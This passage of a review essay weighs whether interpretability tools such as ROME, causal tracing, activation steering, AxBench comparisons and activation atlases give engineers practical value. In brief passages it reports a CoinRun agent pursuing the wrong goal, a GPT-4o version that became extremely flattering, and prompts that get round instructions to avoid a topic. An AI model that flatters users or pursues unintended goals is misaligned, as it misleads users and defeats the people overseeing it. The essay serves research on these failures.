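3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Over 1,000 facts that the model had originally completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. The MLP layers seemed to matter most at that token. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers raised the probability by 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its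 name.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer. The layer turns its input into a list of neuron activations, $k$, then multiplies the list by a matrix $W$ to get its output. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that stores the value $Wk$ under the key $k$. To make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, they need a matrix that returns a new value $v_*$ for the Space Needle's key $k_*$ and changes the values for other keys as little as possible.

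They get $k_*$ by averaging the neuron activations over short random texts that end in "Space Needle". An optimiser then searches for $v_*$, the output that would make the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". The edit is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ records how strongly ordinary text, in this case a sample of Wikipedia, uses each direction among the keys.

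A tiny example shows what $C$ does. Suppose keys have two numbers, $W$ returns every key unchanged, $k_* = (1, 1)$ and the new value should be $(1, 3)$. Suppose also that ordinary text uses the first number more heavily, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, $\Lambda = (0, 2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6)$, and

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 2.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

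The new matrix maps $(1, 1)$ to $(1, 3)$, as required. It maps the common key $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.4)$, a small error, and the rare key $(0, 1)$ to $(0, 2.6)$, a large one. The formula puts most of the error on keys that seldom occur in ordinary text.

### ROME against fine-tuning

A few steps of further training are enough to change a model's answer to one prompt. It is harder to make the change hold when someone rewords the question, while leaving answers about similar subjects unchanged. For example, an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris should not also move the Louvre. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts, to test whether edits meet these requirements. The table gives their results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL. The first three score columns give the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the answer it should have after the edit, and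 the last gives their harmonic mean.

| Method | New fact | New fact, reworded | Similar subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND, a second network that predicts the weight changes | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
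| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

ROME had a similar lead on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scoring 91.5 overall against 68.7 for the best form of fine-tuning. Knowledge Neurons, another method from interpretability research, finds the neurons that seem to hold a fact and alters their weights, but it hardly changed the model's answers.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME against a simple method on the same facts, a comparison that few interpretability papers of the time included. They tried fine-tuning at different layers, on 50 facts, and kept the best layer. But they fine-tuned on a single wording of the new fact, while ROME used random lead-in texts to make the edit hold in different contexts, a penalty to protect the rest of what the model says about the subject, and the Wikipedia statistics. Some of ROME's lead may come from these precautions, which an engineer could try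 to build into fine-tuning too.

### What an edit leaves undone

Fifteen volunteers compared texts written by edited models for 50 of the new facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to choose ROME's text than capped fine-tuning's as more consistent with the new fact, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent. The automatic measure of fluency had not shown this difference.

ROME also handles the consequences of an edited fact less well than its scores suggest. Its edits work in only one direction. After an edit to "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", the model's completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" stays the same, and changing it takes a second edit. An edit can also lead the model to produce unsupported claims. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine,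 which fits the new fact but doesn't follow from it. They warned that even after a successful edit, a model will generate plausible new claims that are likely to be false.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for large-scale use. ROME changes one fact at a time, though its developers were already working on a successor, MEMIT, that edits many at once. An engineer updating a model after a company moved its headquarters would have to list the affected statements herself.

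### Whether the tracing helped

Tracing had pointed to the middle MLP layers, and edits there generalised best, which seemed to support the reasoning behind ROME. But Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked the connection between tracing results and editing success fact by fact.

They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, one at a time. Many seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. They then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine different layers. For each fact and layer, they measured the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the activations around that layer. They also measured the edit's success, meaning the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

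If ROME works because tracing finds where a fact is, then a fact that tracing places at layer 6 should be easier to edit at layer 6 than one it places at layer 17. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was −0.13, so the traced facts were if anything slightly harder to edit there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and that adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

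The edit works, but its success does not depend on finding where the model stores that particular fact. An engineer who skipped the tracing and always edited an early-to-middle layer would do just as well.

One weakness of the test is that ROME succeeds almost everywhere. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left within a layer for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues went some way to meet this. They repeated the analysis with other measures of success, including rewordings and similar subjects, and with other editing methods, among them fine-tuning restricted to one layer or to five. They also tried four other kinds of edit. Take the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", to which the model answers "Spain". Besides changing the answer to "Sweden", they tried to:

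- make the model give whatever it had answered when the subject was noisy;
- make "Spain" less likely;
- make "Spain" more likely;
- make the model answer "Spain" even when the subject was noisy.

The last of these closely imitates causal tracing and has little practical use. It was also the only one where tracing helped noticeably, and tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation there.

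Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit at one layer can override what the model gathers at others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. The result counts most against the idea that tracing an individual fact shows an engineer where to edit it. As Hase and colleagues acknowledged, tracing did help in a coarser way, by drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

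People can now use ROME without doing causal tracing themselves. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements in language models, applied it at the layer that a software toolkit selects by default and noted that this made tracing unnecessary. That default may be based partly on the original tracing work.

The result from Hase and colleagues complicates Casper's highest grade of evidence, which an interpretation can earn by guiding a successful edit. They listed many earlier studies that had tested claims about where a network stores something by editing that place. Unless someone also edits the places the interpretation rules out, a successful edit is weak evidence that the interpretation was right. Their own evidence covers only short English prompts about simple facts, and models of no more than 6 billion parameters. They thought interpretability would probably improve editing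 at some point.

### Steering with a direction

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. A common way to get the direction is a difference of means. An engineer collects texts that show a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and texts that don't, runs both through the model, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha w.$$

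Here $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the two sets of activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength. As the model generates text, a program adds $\alpha w$ to the activation at each token. Turner and colleagues showed in 2023 that adding such a direction could change the sentiment or topic of the text without retraining the model, according to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026).

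In 2023, Zou and colleagues built a wider programme on the same idea, called representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons rather than individual neurons and circuits. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, present it as the alternative to mechanistic work, whose returns they call "roughly nonexistent". They argue that people who study complex systems, such as meteorologists, start from large-scale behaviour, and that engineers can control a model's representations without a mechanistic account of them. Their examples are making models more honest, more robust to attack, and ignorant of dangerous material. The article describes this work as the writers' own, so they are not neutral judges of it.

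Steering is also less reliable than its early successes suggested. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that the effect of steering varies with the concept, prompt wording, dataset and layer, and can weaken on inputs unlike those used to find the steering direction.

### AxBench

The obvious alternative to steering a model is prompting it. For example, an engineer who wants a chatbot to mention the Golden Gate Bridge can write that in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering and prompting on a large scale, along with fine-tuning, sparse autoencoders and several other methods.

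AxBench tests steering methods on 500 concepts taken from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features for Google's Gemma 2 models. For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that included it, and the model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary responses. Every method that learns from labelled examples used this set. The steered models then responded to everyday instructions, and another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A response with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a response with a zero on any of them gets zero, even if it includes the concept throughout.

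Wu and colleagues also measured, by AUROC, how well each method detected a concept in a text. The scores are averages over two layers in each of two models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuning a small change to activations | 0.741 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning all weights (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | not tested |
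| LoRA, fine-tuning a small change to weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Representation engineering's method | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

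In Wu and colleagues' comparison, prompting was the best way to steer models, and its lead was much larger on the bigger model. Autoencoder features steered worse than even a difference of means, which takes very little computation. At detection, features chosen by their published labels did far worse than a classifier that counts words. Using labelled examples to choose the features eliminated that gap but did not improve steering. The representation engineering method, run on differences between randomly paired activations, steered worse than the autoencoder features. This result fits poorly with the claim that the top-down approach is the one that gives control.

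The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering toward them. A direction that detects a concept does not necessarily produce it, just as the layer where tracing finds a fact is not necessarily the best one to edit.

The comparison used the same concepts, the same kind of instructions and the same judge for all the methods. Wu and colleagues tuned the strength of each steering method separately for every concept, trying 14 values on half of the instructions and testing on the other half. For prompting, they used only one prompt per concept, written by a language model, so any unevenness in tuning favoured steering.

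However, the choice of concepts may have hurt the autoencoders. The labels came from an automatic process that often describes a feature by particular words and misses more abstract ideas. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the autoencoders' poor scores were partly due to bad labels.

### Replies to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested that explanation. They ran posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites through Gemma 2 9B and matched autoencoder features to the tags that users had given the posts, such as "baseball". After filtering for features likely to affect the model's output, they steered with the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, the features scored about the same as Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but still below prompting.

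Better labels clearly help, but the comparison with LoRA is loose because Jørgensen and Hansen chose the concepts that their features matched best, while the LoRA score came from the original 500 concepts. The new concepts were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen argued that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That explains why prompting beats steering, but it gives an engineer no reason to use something else. They themselves called feature steering a form of "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production. They thought it more valuable to researchers, who can use it to check whether a feature's label is accurate.

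Methods that directly train the steering direction have come closer to matching prompting. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, which trains on preferences between responses. On Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS substantially narrowed the gap when the aim was to add a concept.

The clearest case for working on a model's internals comes from the opposite task, making the model avoid a concept. A user can write prompts that get round an instruction to avoid a topic. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that RePS held up under attacks of this kind that defeated prompting. Engineers care about this task, and prompting is the method they would try first. RePS involves training, though, and a model fine-tuned to avoid the topic might also resist these attacks.

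Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) made a stronger claim about adding concepts in *Steer Like the LLM*, reporting a method that beat existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on a test of steering a model's persona. They found that a prompt changes a model's activations a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others, a pattern the usual steering methods don't follow. They therefore trained small models to choose the strength of the intervention at each token by imitating the effect of a prompt. Of the steering work here, this comes nearest to what the critics had asked for, because a finding about the model's internals led to a better tool. But the method learns from prompts that already work, so it can't help an engineer who hasn't found such a prompt.

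*From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly compared steering methods with one another or with prompting, and less often with fine-tuning. One favourable result comes from reinforcement learning, which trains models to reason by rewarding correct answers. Sinii and colleagues found in 2025 that adding one trained vector at each layer, with all the weights frozen, could match training the whole model, according to *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025). These vectors come from ordinary training, but they appeal to interpretability researchers because they confine what the model learned to a few places where someone can study it.

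Even a direct comparison with fine-tuning can be uneven. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares steering with LoRA and a relative of LoReFT on 11 tasks with very little training data. The steering methods use two datasets for each task, one to find the direction and one to tune its strength. The fine-tuning methods use only the second because they need example responses, and the first has only labelled prompts.

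## Practical successes that defenders cited before 2024

Comparisons on the scale of AxBench were rare before 2024. People who thought interpretability was already useful tended to cite individual cases, such as ROME, in which researchers had looked inside a network and found or changed something. A case report can show that something is possible, but not how often the method works, because researchers seldom write up failed attempts. It also usually can't show whether there was an easier way to get the same result.

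Some cases still tell an engineer more than others. She would want to know what the researchers found or fixed, and whether they tried anything simpler. She would also want to know whether interpretability found the problem or only explained it afterwards. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie thought that people mostly used it for analysis after the fact, and that it had shown little ability to predict anything. Finally, she would ask whether the explanation held up on new data, which is still an uncommon test. Interpretability researchers often predict what will happen when they alter a mechanism, but they rarely predict how a model will respond to unseen inputs, according to Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

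### Baseballs on whales

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted an overview of what a whole layer of InceptionV1 had learned to recognise. They built it in four steps:

1. Run a million ImageNet training images through the network and, for each image, save the layer's activations at one randomly chosen position.
2. Use a standard algorithm to arrange the million lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar lists close together.
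3. Lay a grid over the map and average the lists in each cell.
4. For each cell, use feature synthesis to make an image that produces roughly the average activations.

The result is an atlas of small synthetic pictures, in which animal heads shade into fur, legs, ground and then water. Carter and colleagues also estimated which class each cell favours. If $h$ is the activation at one position and $\text{logit}_c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$, the contribution of that activation is approximately

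$$h \cdot \nabla_h \,\text{logit}_c,$$

the activation multiplied by the rate at which the score changes with it. They averaged this over the activations in a cell.

To see how the network tells two similar classes apart, Carter and colleagues kept the activations that contributed most to either class and arranged them by the difference between the two contributions. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side seemed to show a detector that responded both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified the image as "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the network classified the image as "baseball".

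They found other patches in the same way. The network seemed to use its steam locomotive detectors to spot a scuba diver's air tank, and it associated noodles with woks more than with frying pans. They then tested ten patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class about 40% of the time, or about half the time when placed in the most effective corner at the most effective size. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the real ones weren't working just by covering part of the picture.

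In *Introducing activation atlases*, OpenAI presented the atlases as a step toward auditing networks and said people could use them to discover unanticipated problems. It reported that noodles in the corner of a picture fooled the network 45% of the time, and that some other patches succeeded up to 93% of the time. Given the average success rate, some of the ten patches must have worked on fewer than half of the photographs.

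The atlas is a strong case of a tool finding a problem before researchers did. Carter and colleagues said it revealed the patches "before we knew to look for them". The patches are predictions about inputs that nobody had shown the network, and making such predictions is the first of the three kinds of task that Casper accepted as evidence of engineering value.

The case that the atlas improved on simpler methods is weaker, because its patches were compared only with random noise. That comparison shows that the patches work but not that the atlas was a good way to find them. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial patches designed by an optimiser were far more effective, and that a different approach would probably be better for finding patches systematically. SNAFUE later found such patches automatically, which supports the second point.

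Bob, from Casper's parable, might also have found the noodle problem. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more pictures of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles, and anyone who looked through those two classes could have noticed this. OpenAI called the noodles the most interesting example because the network had learned a correlation rather than a cause, much like the errors behind unfair or biased models. So the fault most like those engineers worry about was probably also the easiest to find in the data.

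Bob would have had more trouble finding the baseball fault, because few photographs of sharks include a baseball and the fault comes from the network using the same detector for two things. Without looking inside the network, an engineer would have to paste pictures of many objects onto many photographs and check the results. A computer can run that test, but somebody has to think of it first.

Carter and colleagues tested only one network, and the photographs came from its training set. They cautioned that not every comparison between classes reveals a patch, so the ten do not give a success rate for the atlas. They also did not repair the network. They considered the atlases "inadequate to really help researchers iterate on models", partly because nobody could learn much by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks.

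### An agent's mistakes in a video game

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), researchers studied and edited a network that had learned to play a video game. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, cites it as one of two papers motivating research on such networks, along with a paper on AlphaZero's knowledge of chess.

In the game, CoinRun, the player must run and jump past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level at random. The researchers trained their network by reinforcement learning and rewarded it only for collecting the coin. At each moment the network takes one small image of the game as input. It outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate, called the value, of its chance of completing the level.

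The researchers calculated how much each part of a hidden layer raised or lowered the agent's value estimate. They grouped the layer's units into a few combinations that tended to detect things such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies, and displayed each combination as a colour over the image. They could then watch the agent play and see which objects raised or lowered that estimate.

The trained agent failed about one level in 200. The researchers studied a few failures and usually thought they could explain them. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the platform where the agent meant to land had dropped out of view. A common cause was that the network has no memory, so it can't respond to anything outside the current frame. The researchers had left out memory on purpose to make the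 network easier to interpret, since they would then never need to visualise more than one frame at a time.

These explanations are plausible, but someone watching an ordinary replay would also see the buzzsaw disappear behind the enemy. The coloured display adds evidence that the network had been responding to the buzzsaw, which may be useful, but an engineer could probably have guessed the fix without it.

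The display was more useful for two brief errors that the researchers called hallucinations. To find errors, they used a standard statistic from the agent's training, generalised advantage estimation, which measures how much better or worse things turn out than the network expected:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $V_t$ is the value. The constant $\gamma$, set to 0.999, makes later rewards count slightly less, and $\lambda$, set to 0.95, controls how far ahead the sum effectively extends. At one point the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. With no reward, the surprise at the jump was $0.999 \times 0.98 - 0.95 \approx 0.029$, and as the value fell back to about 95% it was roughly $-0.031$. These are large changes for a moment when nothing important happened.

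The display then showed that this happened because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall, for a coin. In the other case, the value dropped from 94% to 85% for one step because the network had mistaken the agent, crouching in grey-blue against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect how the agent played.

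These errors first showed up in the statistic, which used only the rewards and the network's own estimates. The interpretability display explained them afterward, which fits Segerie's description of analysis after the fact. An engineer may still want the explanation, since knowing only that "the value jumps now and then" doesn't tell her much about what to change.

### Making the agent blind

The researchers then tested their account by editing the network's weights by hand. They tried to make one copy of the agent blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left, and ran each copy on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels each agent failed, by what it hit.

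| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Each edit made the agent much worse at avoiding the danger that the edit targeted and left its other abilities almost unchanged. This is better evidence than a successful edit alone, because the edits also had to preserve the agent's ability to avoid other dangers. The agent did collide more often with enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can change direction. The test covered thousands of randomly generated levels, whereas the researchers had examined only a few moments by eye.

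The researchers included a control that many papers lack, making the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself. The original agent then hit one in 32.20% of levels. The edited agent had hit one in 12.76%, so it was only partly blind. They repeated the edit but could not get beyond about 50% blindness without damaging other abilities, and concluded that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws than the feature they had found. Without this control, they might easily have thought that they had found the whole mechanism.

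By Casper's standard, this work belongs to the top grade, because the researchers used an interpretation to guide edits that had the intended effect. But the edits made the agent worse, so they show that the researchers understood part of the network without showing that they could fix a fault in it. Someone who wanted an agent that ignores buzzsaws could have trained one on levels without any.

The study also suggests where such methods are likely to fail. The researchers trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 different levels, and two of them then judged what share of each agent's features they could interpret. Agents trained on 100 levels completed 62% to 64% of new levels, and between 4% and 53% of their features were judged interpretable, depending on the agent and the judge. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99% of new levels, and between 70% and 96% of their features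 were judged interpretable. The judges had some clues about which agent was which and stopped once the trend seemed clear, so the researchers called these results "primarily illustrative". If the trend is real, the agents that most need debugging, those that fail on more than a third of new levels, are also the hardest to interpret.

### What the agent wanted

A year later, researchers found a more serious fault in agents that play CoinRun. In the usual game the coin is always at the end of the level, so training can't distinguish an agent that is looking for the coin from one that is running to the end. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) reported in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* that when the coin is somewhere else, the agent still avoids obstacles skilfully but runs to the end of the level instead of going for the coin.

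Someone who suspected that the agent might have learned the wrong goal discovered this by moving the coin, without needing to look inside the network. The earlier display had correctly shown that coins raised the network's value estimate in ordinary levels, but it did not show what the agent would do when the coin was not at the end of the level.

jbkjr and Langosco also applied the 2020 methods to an agent, and a commenter on their post pointed out some difficulties. They had used the altered levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure how much those features mattered. A coin feature could therefore have kept some influence and still have missed the selection. The commenter also warned about naming features from the images that excite them most. In the 2020 study, every example image for one feature contained a buzzsaw, but the feature often responded to platforms with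 no buzzsaw near them.

### Casper's list of six feats

Casper knew that researchers had used interpretability to do useful things. His complaint about successes was directed mainly at the circuits researchers in AI safety. In his sequence, he asked readers to imagine hearing that these researchers had, by meticulously studying circuits, managed to:

- reverse-engineer an image generator and repurpose it so that people could control the images it makes;
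- find the neurons responsible for biases and for weakness to adversarial inputs, and successfully remove them;
- find and label the kinds of input on which networks tend to fail;
- debug a model well enough to greatly reduce its errors in a high-stakes setting;
- find hundreds of copy-and-paste attacks that a person can understand;
- rediscover trojans that a person can understand.

One critic asked readers how "shocked and impressed" they would be if a circuits paper did any of six things that papers from outside circuits research had already done. He thought that readers who would be impressed were holding circuits research to a lower standard than other research.

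The question is a good way to expose a double standard. But the evidence about circuit analysis is that other methods did these things and it had not as of early 2023, not that a reader would be surprised. Casper was also comparing the best results of a large field with those of a small part of it, and a larger field will have more successes to choose from.

The two groups are also less distinct than they appear in the list. Chris Olah, whose work on circuits Casper had reviewed, helped create the activation atlas. The edits to the CoinRun agent used a method that its developers described as a primitive form of circuit editing. Both cases come fairly close to matching an item on the list, but the atlas led to ten tested patches rather than hundreds, and the CoinRun edits removed a useful ability rather than a bias.

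Near the end of his sequence, Casper, a persistent critic of the field, listed about 20 works that he thought had competitively provided insights engineers could use. Some predicted how a network would handle unusual inputs, and others edited or repurposed a network. He found the papers inspiring but called the list subjective and incomplete. He wanted more tools that need few resources, run automatically and have been shown to work on a task that matters, and he recommended trying them on real systems as well as on benchmarks.

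### Potts's reply

Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford who has worked on interpreting language models, answered the sceptics directly. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wrote that people often define the field as analysis and then complain that it doesn't improve anything. In his view the best techniques tend to be those that researchers can use to improve models directly, and it is unfair to say that there have been few of them. His examples include work from well before 2024:

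| What researchers studied | What Potts thinks it improved |
|---|---|
| Which parts of an image drive a classifier's decision, with a new method by Zeiler and Fergus in 2013 | Image classification, with a network that set the state of the art on ImageNet |
| Induction heads | State space models, including H3 and BASED |
| Causal abstraction, which tests whether parts of a network play the role of variables in a simpler program | Steering of language models |
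| Register tokens, extra inputs that a vision model can use as working space | Vision transformers |
| Attention, including outlier values and tokens that attract attention regardless of their content | Many basic features of current models |
| The limits of older ways of telling a transformer where each word is | Newer methods that helped models handle much longer texts |

Induction heads are the most relevant example, since they came from the circuits research that Casper had criticised as toy work. A state space model is an alternative to the transformer that reads a text by updating a running summary of fixed size, so it can't look back at earlier words as an induction head does. The discovery of induction heads gave designers of state space models a specific ability to aim for. If Potts is right that it led to better designs, then a finding about a very simple mechanism was useful, though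 not as a debugging tool. Designers could perhaps have learned as much by observing, without studying the internals, that transformers are good at repeating patterns.

New architectures normally have to compete with older ones on shared tests, so the criticism that they lack a baseline applies less to these examples. But such tests measure the final model, not what interpretability contributed to it. Judging that contribution requires knowing whether the designers would have reached the same idea by trial and error, which a list of successes doesn't show. The steering example is even more doubtful, because prompting beat every steering method in AxBench, which Potts helped create.

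The sceptics Potts was answering sometimes cite Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the claim that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat systems designed around human knowledge. Potts replied that interpretability research can lead to proposals that don't build in any human ideas about the task. His example was the encoding of word positions. Researchers studied the weaknesses of older encodings and found ones that scaled better, and he argued that simply making the old ones bigger would not have worked.

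Much of his argument depends on what counts as interpretability. He included informal studies of how networks learn and behave, even when researchers relied on intuition and trial and error, and concluded that there was little room to deny that interpretability helps. That conclusion is hard to dispute under such a broad definition, but the definition also covers a lot of ordinary engineering. Casper had instead concluded from the same vagueness that the word "interpretability" was not very useful to an engineer.

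Potts and Casper also disagreed about what should count as a practical success. Potts listed improvements in what models can do. Casper wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress because that would leave less time for safety research and regulation. He thought researchers should judge a tool by how much it improves safety relative to capabilities. By that measure, a better architecture would be a drawback as much as a success.

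Potts agreed with the critics about safety more than his list of improvements would suggest. He was hopeful about the long run, but thought the gains so far had come mostly from testing models' behaviour, adjusting their training and designing the surrounding software well. He discussed a version of GPT-4o that had become extremely flattering. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes informally, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knew, no analysis of the model's circuits or activations had given a warning or suggested the fix. "I still don't have a success story to point to here," Potts wrote. He said that if he were responsible for judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment alongside them.

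## Whether engineers use the tools

The critics' last charge was that working engineers, like Potts, mostly relied on other methods. In 2023 neither Casper nor Segerie had much direct evidence for this, though it should be the easiest charge to check, since it only requires finding out what engineers do.

Casper wrote that interpretability tools "aren't used much by engineers working on real alignment problems". Elsewhere in his sequence he claimed that practitioners in general hadn't widely adopted them, and cited Doshi-Velez and Kim, Krishnan, and his own survey with Räuker. The first two works are arguments about what interpretability is for, and the survey is a review of papers, so none of them contains observations of engineers at work. Casper knew the field well and may have been right, but he was reporting his own impression.

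Segerie offered more evidence, most of it anecdotal. He had never seen anyone in industry use GradCAM, one of the two saliency methods that had passed the random-weights test. He had organised two hackathons on spurious correlations, and none of the participants tried interpretability even though he strongly encouraged it. He admitted that this was weak evidence. He also wrote that no interpretability technique was publicly known to be used in production in the most advanced models, such as ChatGPT.

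Segerie's most concrete example was the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The filter compares an embedding of each generated image with a list of taboo concepts and blocks the image if it is too similar to any of them. Segerie thought the developers would have used a tool from interpretability if the field had produced anything more convenient. But they may have stopped at the first method that seemed good enough. The filter also resembles a linear probe, one of interpretability's own tools, in that it measures how closely a network's representation points in chosen directions.

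Segerie had better examples for his claim that interpretability explains things only after the fact. One was grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and much later starts to get new inputs right. Researchers saw this in the test scores and only then looked inside the network. Another was the discovery of induction heads. Researchers tested models on random sequences during training and saw that they suddenly learn to copy, and induction heads explained this afterwards. Segerie asked readers for counterexamples, and the baseball patch from the activation atlas is one.

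He also mentioned two uses himself: architectures inspired by induction heads, and a method, very like the logit lens, that made language models run faster. He counted both as harms because they made models more capable.

### What practitioners report

Interviews with practitioners give a different picture, mainly because they cover a wider set of tools. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2019) drew on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. The other thirty or so described how their organisations used explanations. The main users were engineers, who wanted to check and debug models before deployment. Of the eight deployed uses the paper lists, five were for engineers and the other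 three were for loan officers, an insurer's risk analysts, and moderators dealing with malicious reviews.

Six of the eight relied on feature importance, also called feature attribution, the group of methods that includes saliency maps. The most common version was the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the model's score when it knows only the inputs in the set $S$, and let $n$ be the number of inputs. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

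$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

the average change in the score when the model learns $i$, over all the orders in which it could learn the inputs. Suppose a loan model gives an applicant 10 points knowing nothing, 30 knowing only her income, 20 knowing only her debts, and 60 knowing both. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 30. Debt adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values add up to 50, exactly the gap between 10 and 60.

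In all three uses for people other than engineers, the organisations judged explanations by this property, which is called completeness. But Shapley values have it by construction, so if the organisations used exact Shapley values, their explanations could not have failed the test. Passing also does not show whether a loan officer made better decisions.

No interviewee reported deploying a technique that tries to explain a model as a whole, although some studied such techniques in research. Much mechanistic work belongs in that category. The findings therefore conflict with Casper's claim if "interpretability tools" includes feature importance, but fit it for the work he mostly had in mind. The study is also old and covers a selected group. Most of the organisations that described their use of explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practices for AI,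 and the interviews took place before researchers had found circuits in language models. Some of the use was not the engineers' idea. One research scientist said that "explainability was strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and sometimes it was done only to meet a requirement.

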